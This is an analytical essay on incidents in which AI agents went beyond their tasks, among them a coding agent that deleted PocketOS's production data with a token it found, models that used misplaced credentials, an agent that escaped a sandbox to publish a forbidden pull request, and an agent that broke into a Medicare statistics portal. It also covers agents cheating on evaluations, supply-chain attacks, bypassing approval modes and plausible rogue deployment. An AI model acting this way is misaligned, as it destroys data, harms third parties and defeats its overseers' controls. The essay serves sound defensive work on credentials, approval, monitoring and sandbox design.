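PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during its task and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage space where a hosted application keeps its data. It needed a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

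Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that nothing in Railway's process warned him it could also delete any volume. That makes the token a misconfiguration. Railway largely agrees. In the company's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that the token covered the whole account, and that the easiest setup path produced a broader token than the work required.

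Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full administrative rights. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace, one project or one environment. Both seem partly right, since Railway's tokens mostly limit where the holder can act, not what the holder can do there. A token for the staging environment would have protected the production data. But Crane thought his token could do nothing but change domains, and only Railway's login scheme for outside applications seems to offer permissions that specific.

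Under its standing rules, the agent was never to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, but an employee who understood why the rule existed would have applied it here too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, but it's weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible and contrite explanation whether or not it's accurate. The guess is still believable. Wiping a broken test volume and starting again is a common repair, and it would have been harmless if the volume had been the right one.

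PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived for their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote his account before anyone knew whether the missing data still existed. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane feared.

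### Other people's tokens and a missing machine

Anthropic had already reported some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking for permission.

The video commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, by Claudius Papirus, describes two examples from inside Anthropic. In one, someone asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the machine, found an access token that another person had misplaced, and used that instead of asking the user to log in. In the other, the model had no tool for consulting an internal knowledge base, so it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used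 it to question a bot there. The American Bazaar mentions the same two cases.

These two accounts are second-hand and very short, and neither describes any damage or what the model's instructions said about credentials. The misplaced GitHub token looks like a misconfiguration, but the Slack token may have been on the machine for a good reason. The cases are still useful because agents routinely encounter missing logins. The correct response was a one-line message to the user.

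OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a third example, which involved no misplaced secret. OpenAI was internally using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one session, the model found that a resource it had been using was missing. It began logging in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do this and rates the incident as low in severity.

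The model could enter its user's machines because it had its user's access. This permission was generous but not evidently a misconfiguration, since people can normally log in to their own machines. The boundary between employees was properly configured and held.

### An upload to GitHub

The same article describes a more serious case, though it happened during an internal evaluation and wasn't strictly deployed work. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can see if the project is public.

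The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent about an hour finding a way around the restriction and then opened the pull request. OpenAI calls the weakness a vulnerability and doesn't describe a faulty setting, so there is no basis for calling it a misconfiguration.

The model could have finished its assigned task by posting to Slack. The sandbox blocked only a step that OpenAI had told the model not to take. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up on the pull request because they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox. That suggests they had also tried to follow the wrong instructions, and that the new model was mainly more persistent. If so, the older models' good record was partly due to their lack of skill.

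OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The contestants probably benefited, but OpenAI lost control over when and how to publish its own result, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was asked to research Australian medical spending. The task wasn't a security exercise, and nobody had asked the agent to attack anything.

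Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file.

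OpenAI told the agency that this was a security vulnerability, and agency staff later confirmed that one existed. The published emails contain no evidence of a misconfiguration. They also don't include the agent's prompt, so it's unclear whether anyone had told it to use only public data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met access controls and worked around them. An access control is a fairly clear sign to a visitor that the owner doesn't want them there, although it isn't an instruction from the operator.

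According to OpenAI, the incident happened during an internal evaluation, and the agent reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it saw patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, but unlike the agents in the previous section, it had no practice target to confuse with a real system.

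### Why old faults matter more

Railway's interface had always carried out a deletion as soon as someone with a valid token requested it. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts had relied on this behaviour for years. A script deletes a volume only where its programmer told it to, so the lack of a confirmation step rarely mattered. By April 2026, the interface's callers included AI agents, but it still required no confirmation.

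The same goes for the token in the unrelated file. An employee who found it would probably have ignored it or asked a colleague what it was for. An agent trying to find out why its access fails has a reason to read every configuration file it can open, and it can do so in seconds. A token is a string of characters that doesn't show what it is for, so trying it is often the quickest way to learn what it permits.

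Employees also know things that nobody has written down. They may know that a server called "old" still handles payments, or that only the finance team should use a certain working password. A company can operate with many bad settings as long as everyone knows which ones to leave alone. Abdelwahab similarly writes that production and staging mean different things to a person even if the interface treats them identically. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on.

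These are one engineer's impressions, not measurements, and Railway has an obvious interest in presenting the problem as new. Crane thinks deletion without confirmation was indefensible, whoever requested it. He may well be right, since people can also paste the wrong identifier into a command. Agents make this old fault more urgent, and they make it harder to treat each case as one person's bad luck. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so if it tends to try misplaced tokens at one company, it will probably do so at the others.

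### An expired credential and three others

Suppose a company runs two applications, one for bookings and one for billing, and each has a test environment and a production environment. In each of these four environments, a credential can permit four kinds of action: reading data, installing new code, changing settings and deleting things. That makes 16 separate permissions.

An agent has to repair the test environment for bookings. It needs two of the 16 permissions, to read data there and to install new code, but its credential expired overnight. While looking for the cause, it finds three other credentials it can read: one in an old script for changing web domains, one that a colleague left in a settings file, and one that belongs to the nightly backup job.

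If all three are account-wide tokens that never expire, each one carries all 16 permissions, so the agent can go ahead with the repair using any of them. It will also have 14 permissions that the task doesn't require, including permission to delete both production databases. Usually nothing bad will happen, which is part of the problem, because the company will see a successful repair and have no reason to check how the agent did it.

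Now suppose the company had limited each credential to its own job and had it expire soon afterwards.

| Credential | What it permits | Permissions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain script | Changing settings in bookings production | 1 | 15 minutes per change |
| Colleague's | Reading data and installing code in billing test | 2 | 8 hours |
| Backup job | Reading data in both production environments | 2 | 30 minutes a night |

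Most of these credentials probably no longer work. The backup credential, for example, is valid for 30 minutes a day, or about 2% of the time. Even if all three were valid at once, they would grant 5 of the 16 permissions in total. None of the 5 allows deletion or applies to the environment the agent is trying to repair, so using them wouldn't help it finish.

Five permissions can still do harm. Two of them let the agent read all the customer data in both applications. The company can't remove these two without breaking its backups, so it has to store the credential that grants them somewhere the agent can't read. The first credential shouldn't be stored in a readable file either, because a script can use it to change domain settings and break the company's website.

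Shorter credential lifetimes leave fewer usable credentials for an agent to find, but they also block the agent's work more often, and each block can lead it to search for other access. An agent with one-hour credentials and a six-hour job will run into five expiries before it finishes. The company therefore needs a service that automatically renews a credential for the same task and refuses requests for anything broader with a message explaining whom to ask.

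Railway offers something like the second design. Its newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens, stores none of them on disk, and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that, because the set of tools is fixed, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The agent at PocketOS bypassed the safer routes with an old token it found on disk, and an agent could bypass the new connection the same way as long as such tokens exist.

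### Separate identities and separate environments

Many agents work under the identity of the person who started them, which is convenient because they can immediately use everything that person uses. This also let OpenAI's model enter its user's other machines. If the agent had had its own identity, with access only to the machine it was working on, its attempts to enter those machines would have failed, as did its attempts to enter the colleagues' machines.

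Separate identities also make mistakes easier to investigate. When an agent uses an employee's token, the service's log shows the employee. With its own identity, the log shows which agent made the request, and the company can cut off that agent without locking anyone out. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. Those logs are worth much less if they can't distinguish the agent from its user. (OpenAI's package server had a version of this problem, since many runs shared one credential.)

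The added work is mostly administrative. Someone has to create the identities, decide what each may do, and remove them when the work ends. A company with 20 employees and 500 short-lived agents would need to automate this. It will also get the permissions wrong at first, usually by making them too narrow, and staff who are tired of failed jobs will be tempted to hand over a broad token. Abdelwahab's description of PocketOS shows how easily a company can end up with a broad token without anyone choosing to.

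PocketOS had apparently followed the older practice of separating test from production, and the agent was working in its staging environment. But the agent could read a credential there that also worked in production, so the separation did not protect production data from anyone or anything that used it. An operator can check for this fairly simply by listing every secret that an agent in the test environment can read and confirming that production accepts none of them.

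The strictest arrangement puts production in a different account, so an account-wide token from the test account can't affect it. Companies then pay for two sets of infrastructure and have to keep them similar, or the test environment no longer predicts what will happen in production. Developers also like to test with real data, and copying customer records into the test environment removes much of the protection. Railway has a milder option that lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other team members can still release code to it but can't see its settings or logs.

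### Approval, delay and backups

Crane wants services to protect destructive actions with a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own. He suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent can do that. His other examples include a text message to a person's phone, which is a better check, and an email, which might be too if the agent can't read the mailbox.

The service that carries out the action has to enforce the check. Crane argues that an instruction in a prompt is only advice, and one of OpenAI's minor incidents supports him. The model started a second copy of a coding agent in a mode that skips approval, to reach a tool it could have reached without doing so. Approval is a weak control if the agent can choose a mode that skips it.

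People also have to understand what they are approving. Crane would have learned very little from a request to delete a volume identified by a string of random characters, but he would probably have stopped at a request to delete "the production database, last used one minute ago". Railway's dashboard can collect proposed changes and show them together for review before any takes effect. This helps with a problem OpenAI describes, in which every step looks acceptable on its own but the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI uses a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

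Interruptions are the main drawback of requiring approval. An agent that waits for a person at every step saves little work, and someone who has approved 50 harmless requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and to make as many actions as possible reversible.

Delaying erasure can make deletions reversible at little cost. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a user deleted through its dashboard, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has now extended the delay to the interface. If that delay had been in place in April, Crane could have restored the volume as soon as he noticed it was gone. The delay adds two days of storage costs and is awkward for data that a company must erase promptly. It also helps only if someone notices the deletion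 within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes, but an archive that staff open once a month could easily be permanently erased before anyone noticed.

Sending an email or publishing code can't be undone in practice, even though neither looks destructive. Delays don't help with an upload that the public can see immediately, and a rule about deletion alone would not have covered OpenAI's GitHub case. These actions need approval beforehand, or a queue that holds them until a person has reviewed them.

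Backups are the last protection, and they should require different credentials from the data they copy. Crane complains that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request removed both. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups appear unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. By either account, PocketOS could not use its own token to reach a backup recent enough to help. Railway recovered the data from its own side, where the agent's token did not work.

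A small company can arrange this itself by sending copies of its data to a second provider under an account that no agent uses. It has to pay for the storage and occasionally check that the copies can be restored. If it has to restore from a copy, it will lose whatever changed since the last one, so with a nightly backup PocketOS would have lost up to a day of bookings instead of three months.

### A way to report being blocked

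These controls restrict what an agent can do once it starts looking for another route. A company can also make the agent less likely to look for one by giving it an easy way to hand the problem to a person, which helped with some models in the experiments on impossible tasks.

An agent whose credential has expired could have a command that sends the error to whoever manages credentials and ends or pauses the job. Its instructions should say that stopping for this reason is acceptable. Someone also has to answer the report, preferably soon, and overnight jobs will sometimes achieve nothing. Managers who wanted an agent because it works at night may find that hard to accept. The agent might also report problems it could have solved properly, which would waste some of the time it was supposed to save.

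The command is no substitute for narrow permissions. OpenAI's model spent an hour getting around a sandbox even though it had a permitted way to deliver its result. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and says that training them to remember better also improved their behaviour. That's encouraging, but a company renting a model can't verify the improvement, though it can verify what an access token permits.

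### Who answers for a stranger's system

PocketOS chose its coding tool and its hosting company, and could dispute the terms with them afterwards. Crane blames both companies and says he has contacted lawyers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Crane as a deployer of the agent. Railway, Cursor and PocketOS plausibly share the blame, since Railway designed the token, Cursor supplied the agent, and PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it.

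Services Australia had made no decisions about the agent and didn't know it existed. It couldn't see the agent's instructions, and it could limit the agent's access only by having no vulnerabilities. OpenAI had both built the agent and was running it, so it had no supplier or customer to share the blame with, but it's not clear that the company had broken any law.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reports that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. But according to the same article, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered whether the access was legal. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access and learned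 of it only in August.

A government review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be liable for not taking proper precautions, even if no one could be shown to have intended the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said it should never be possible to argue that someone "did not know the computer was loaded".

Australia's proposal for mandatory AI incident reporting is at an early stage. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November but didn't release the review's findings. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" making it mandatory. Albanese went further, saying companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator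 after OpenAI breach* (2026). He also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, in legislation planned for 2027.

Liability is harder to assign when the developer and the operator are different companies. Suppose an agent run by a firm like PocketOS breaks into a stranger's server. The firm chose the task and the permissions, but it had no part in training the model and may not understand how the model behaves when it gets stuck. Making only the firm liable would give developers little reason to improve that behaviour. But if the stranger had to prove which company was at fault, they would need records they can't see. A reasonable compromise would let the stranger claim from the operator, which at least knows which agent it was running, and let the operator recover part of the cost from the developer or a service provider. Australia's announced plans are aimed mostly at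 AI companies, so they leave much of this undecided.

Owners of affected systems also need to find out quickly. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days. The agency took 5 more days to confirm the vulnerability. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, because a company can report an incident only after noticing it.

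Monitoring would shorten the first and longest delay. In October, OpenAI's strategy chief Jason Kwon told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models while tests are running, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae reports in *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason to think such monitoring can work. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. METR also warns that the catalogue relies mainly on public reports, so it would not include any worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

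The Australian government was also slow to handle OpenAI's warning. OpenAI sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in.

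## What the cases share, where they differ and how often they occur

The table compares fourteen cases, twelve from earlier sections and two from AISI tests not discussed earlier. "Misdescribed" means the operators had given the agent false information about what it could reach.

| Case | Task blocked? | What was open | Was the route forbidden? | Did the agent recognise the boundary? | Who was harmed | Who noticed |
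|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Docker interface | Yes | Misconfiguration | Not published | Not published | Nobody | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training, timestamp | Yes | Excess privileges | Unmentioned | Not published | Nobody | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI training, copied library | Apparently not | Vulnerability | Implied by the task | It had doubts | Nobody | OpenAI, in a later review |
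| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Often | Broad permission, vulnerabilities, exposed credentials | Prompt allowed one vulnerability only | Often | Hugging Face, a Modal customer | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Opus 4.7, company with the same name | Unclear | Misconfiguration | Misdescribed | Saw that the company was real, assumed permission | The company | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | Unclear | Misconfiguration | Misdescribed | Briefly | Owners of 15 systems | PyPI, then Anthropic in a later review |
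| Anthropic's internal model | Yes | Misconfiguration | Misdescribed | Late, then stopped | A company | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Misconfiguration | Unmentioned | Rarely | A third party | Anthropic, seven months later |
| AISI's July cyber ranges | Some agents thought so | Broad permission | Unmentioned | Mixed evidence | Nobody, as far as AISI knows | A maintainer, a bystander, AISI |
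| AISI's unsolvable test | Yes | Nothing that worked | Out of scope | Not published | Nobody | AISI |
| PocketOS | Yes | Misconfiguration | Loosely, by a general rule | Unclear | PocketOS and its customers | Its founder |
| NanoGPT upload | No | Vulnerability | Yes, but instructions conflicted | Not published | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Vulnerability | Not published | Not published | Services Australia | OpenAI, weeks later |
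| AISI's Zero Energy range | No | Misconfiguration | Unmentioned | Not published | Nobody | AISI |

Seven of the fourteen cases depended on a clear misconfiguration, but they involved only four different mistakes. Four of the seven happened through the same open connection in Irregular's environments. The other three involved the Docker interface, the token at PocketOS and a router in the Zero Energy test. In four more cases, agents exploited a vulnerability, so correcting every setting would not have prevented every case.

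### Cases that lack a condition

Three cases happened without a blocked task: the copied library, the upload to GitHub and Zero Energy.

Zero Energy is the newest of the three. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI intended the agents to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs.

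It's hard to fault the agents for this. AISI had told them to take over the network and given them no planned route, so they couldn't tell a builder's mistake from a weakness they were supposed to find. The main harm from the misconfiguration was that AISI learned less than it wanted about whether the models could get in from outside.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security exercise that was impossible to solve because of a misconfiguration. The agent wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and tried to get from there into the infrastructure running the exercise. It set off a security alert and found no way in, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. There may be many near misses like this, because companies have little reason to publish anything about failed attempts.

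The Hugging Face case is the clearest exception to the condition that the agent doesn't treat the route as forbidden. The case of the agent that copied the library may be another.

Even a mistaken belief that a task is blocked may matter. In some of the July runs, according to AISI, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the exercise within its scope. But some agents took unsanctioned action even when they had the instructions they needed. So the three conditions describe a common pattern, and only one of them, an opening the agent can get through, is strictly required.

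### Harm and discovery

Strangers were harmed only where the agents could reach the internet, so the amount of damage is a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved. o1-preview and Anthropic's internal model each lost a target and searched the network for it. o1-preview found a management interface on a test machine, while Anthropic's model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses on the real internet.

Willison called the attacks in AISI's July runs "entirely unsurprising" given the permissive set-up. That criticism is fair, but the set-up doesn't explain why agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, or why five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action.

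In six cases, the developer learned what its agent had done only by reviewing old records. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on which companies have searched and how thoroughly. Developers also run many more agents now than in 2024 and have a reason to look, so a higher count in 2026 does not necessarily mean that agents behave worse.

The column on recognising the boundary is the least reliable, because an agent that never mentions a boundary may have missed it or may have noticed it without writing about it. In AISI's study of cheating, models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

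### Three readings

The agents may have been troubleshooting, with a poor sense of which faults they were supposed to fix. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's replays. The internal model always used the command for ending the task if it had just found its target gone, and Opus 4.7 always stopped when an operator's note prohibited access. These results are stronger evidence than an agent's own explanation, because Anthropic changed one thing and saw the behaviour change.

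Reward hacking better explains what the agents accepted as success, such as the flag that o1-preview printed to a log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to score well, whichever account of their motive is right. Reward hacking is also widespread. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its old transcripts and found models that had successfully cheated, for instance by looking up walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges online.

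Reward hacking doesn't explain the PocketOS case well, because the agent was doing routine work and no scorer was involved. Training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, and the habit may have carried over. But if reward hacking includes behaviour that was only rewarded in the past, it can explain almost any behaviour, which makes it less useful as an explanation.

The most worrying interpretation of these cases is that agents pursue access because it helps with nearly any goal. In a weak sense, this is true whenever an agent gained access to finish its task, but it is also true of people whose work requires access. The stronger claim is that agents seek more access than their task needs, and some details suggest that they do. Anthropic's internal model installed a script for controlling a stranger's machine, and the early Opus 4.6 changed settings to make a machine easier to enter. On OpenAI's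 package server, agents created administrator accounts and read hundreds of stored secrets. Each of these actions might still have served the agent's task.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust, for instance against a company's determined effort to shut it down.

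METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is the best evidence against the strong version, but the assessment was voluntary, companies could withdraw from it silently, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. The report also predates the Hugging Face intrusion.

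Most of these cases seem to have begun as troubleshooting, and several, including the Docker episode and the July attack, seem to have ended as reward hacking. The evidence that agents wanted access beyond what their tasks required is weak. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case, and an agent could easily shift from one kind of behavior to another during a long run.

### What would tell them apart

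An agent that is only troubleshooting should stop when someone tells it plainly where the boundary is. Opus 4.7 stopped, but Mythos 5 often didn't in AISI's replays, so troubleshooting alone doesn't explain its behavior.

Giving an agent a way to report the fault doesn't settle whether it is troubleshooting or working for a score, since either kind of agent would report the fault if doing so lost it no marks, as in Anthropic's replays. A tester could instead give half marks for a correct report and full marks for the flag. If agents report faults when reporting loses them no marks but stop when it does, they are working for the score.

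To test whether an agent is pursuing access, a tester could give it the correct answer halfway through the task, confirm that the scorer will accept it, and watch what the agent does next. A troubleshooter and a reward hacker would both submit the answer. If the agent first created a spare account, or kept a password it no longer needed, neither of those explanations would account for its behavior. The July agents came close to this situation by accident. They could already produce their flags, but they didn't believe the scorer would accept them.

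Existing cases are hard to test in these ways because outsiders usually can't run the models involved. METR has asked companies to let them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to reproduce incidents, search the training data for similar ones, and find out whether the agent would have gone further under other circumstances. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see what difference that makes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

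### Why the published rates don't compare

Anthropic found its first three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, but almost none of that difference can safely be attributed to the agents.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems, whereas AISI also counted lesser actions such as registering accounts with outside services. If AISI had counted only successful break-ins, its total would apparently have been zero.

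Many of Anthropic's runs may have been short exercises that worked properly, whereas AISI's agents all faced the same difficult challenge on two ranges.

Leaving aside incidents on tasks that aren't blocked, the chance of an incident in a run is the chance that the task is blocked, times the chance that a blocked task has an open route, times the chance that the agent takes an open route. Suppose 1% of one developer's tasks are blocked, 2% of those have an open route, and its agent takes such a route half the time. That developer will see an incident in 1 run in 10,000. Suppose another developer runs only blocked tasks with open routes, and its agent takes them 8% of the time. The second developer will report a rate 800 times higher, even though its agent takes open routes about one-sixth as often.

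For anyone deciding whether to trust an agent, the most important figure is how often it takes an open route when its task is blocked, and developers mostly don't publish that. A route was presumably open in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, and agents took it in six, but the number of blocked tasks is unknown. If all six runs had blocked tasks and there were 60 such tasks in total, the agents took the route 10% of the time. If there were 60,000, they took it once in 10,000. Anthropic's replays come closer to measuring this rate, but they start just before a harmful step, when the agent has already gone a long way toward it.

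Rates also vary widely between models, which an average doesn't show. In AISI's July runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but if each run had carried a 5% risk, there would still be about a one in ten chance of that result.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents is the broadest collection so far. METR scores each one for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for *deception*, what it did to avoid detection. More than half (25) involve both to some degree. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review.

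A catalogue like this can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur, because nobody knows how many runs it came from or how many similar incidents are missing. METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and kept the most interesting. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference between the two companies could just as well come from Anthropic publishing more detail as from its models misbehaving more often.

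The catalogue is better evidence of what kinds of misbehaviour occur and how someone might catch them. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour from the 44 cases.

METR also reports that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. The share of successes that involve cheating is easy to misread because it leaves out failed runs. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 4 out of 100 runs, whatever the task. If it also succeeds honestly in 80 runs on an easy task, about 5% of its successes are cheats. If it succeeds honestly in only 4 runs on a very hard task, the share is 50%. Cheating looks ten times as common on the hard task, although the agent cheats equally often on both. The 50% figure is the more worrying one for somebody trying to measure what a model can do, because half of the apparent successes don't reflect its ability to do the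 task.

### What changes the rate

The largest reported effect comes from the production harness, which is the software around the model, and its standing instructions. Together they can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, although OpenAI calls the experiments behind that figure preliminary. The exact comparison is unclear because one passage of OpenAI's report names ChatGPT's harness and another names Codex's.

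OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, which makes the result hard to use. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall below 0.2%, but in an experiment with 30,000 agents that could still mean nearly 60 agents attacking infrastructure. One agent was enough to start the message board that about 1,200 eventually used. The comparison also changed several things at once. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, while OpenAI's research tests use short, generic instructions, so the wording may account for much of the drop. If so, evaluators could use Codex's wording without the rest of the product.

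How often agents do this also depends on the model. In a simulation based partly on what it had learned from earlier incidents, AISI measured how often models carried out a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. All the targets were simulated, and AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

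These rates don't describe ordinary use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes already looked unpromising when it started. AISI also warns that the model may have detected signs of a simulation. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model might behave better if it identifies the task as a test, or attack more readily if it concludes that the target isn't real.

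Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. Some attacks also went ahead despite instructions stating that there was no internet connection. Astra attacked more often than the two older models, even though it often asked for permission first and they never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

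By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, although the system card describes them.

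Both results could be right. Agents probably don't get stuck on most coding tasks, so OpenAI's simulation would be weak evidence of what Astra does when it gets stuck on a hacking exercise. Part of Astra's higher rate in AISI's headline figure may also reflect greater skill, because that figure counts completed attacks. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models.

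In another test, OpenAI deliberately tempted the models with a second flag that they could reach through the software around the exercise. Sol tried to get it most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it as a test. In at least half of the attempts, Astra considered how it would be graded in its reasoning.

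Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It took unsanctioned action in 3% of the July runs, completed a simulated supply-chain attack 6.3% of the time, and went for OpenAI's planted flag more than half the time. Cheating in AISI's tests included looking up solutions online, which is much milder than attacking a stranger's software. All five models in that study tried to cheat at least sometimes, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more. Its figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the attempts could have missed some.

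## Designing sandboxes for agents that search for other routes

Whether an agent takes an unintended route depends largely on the model, so operators have limited influence over it. They have more control over how often a task is blocked and a route is open, because they choose the tasks and build the environment. If an operator halves the share of blocked tasks and closes nine in ten of the open routes, incidents on blocked tasks should fall to about a twentieth of their previous number, whichever agent is running.

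### Keeping the agent away from the controls

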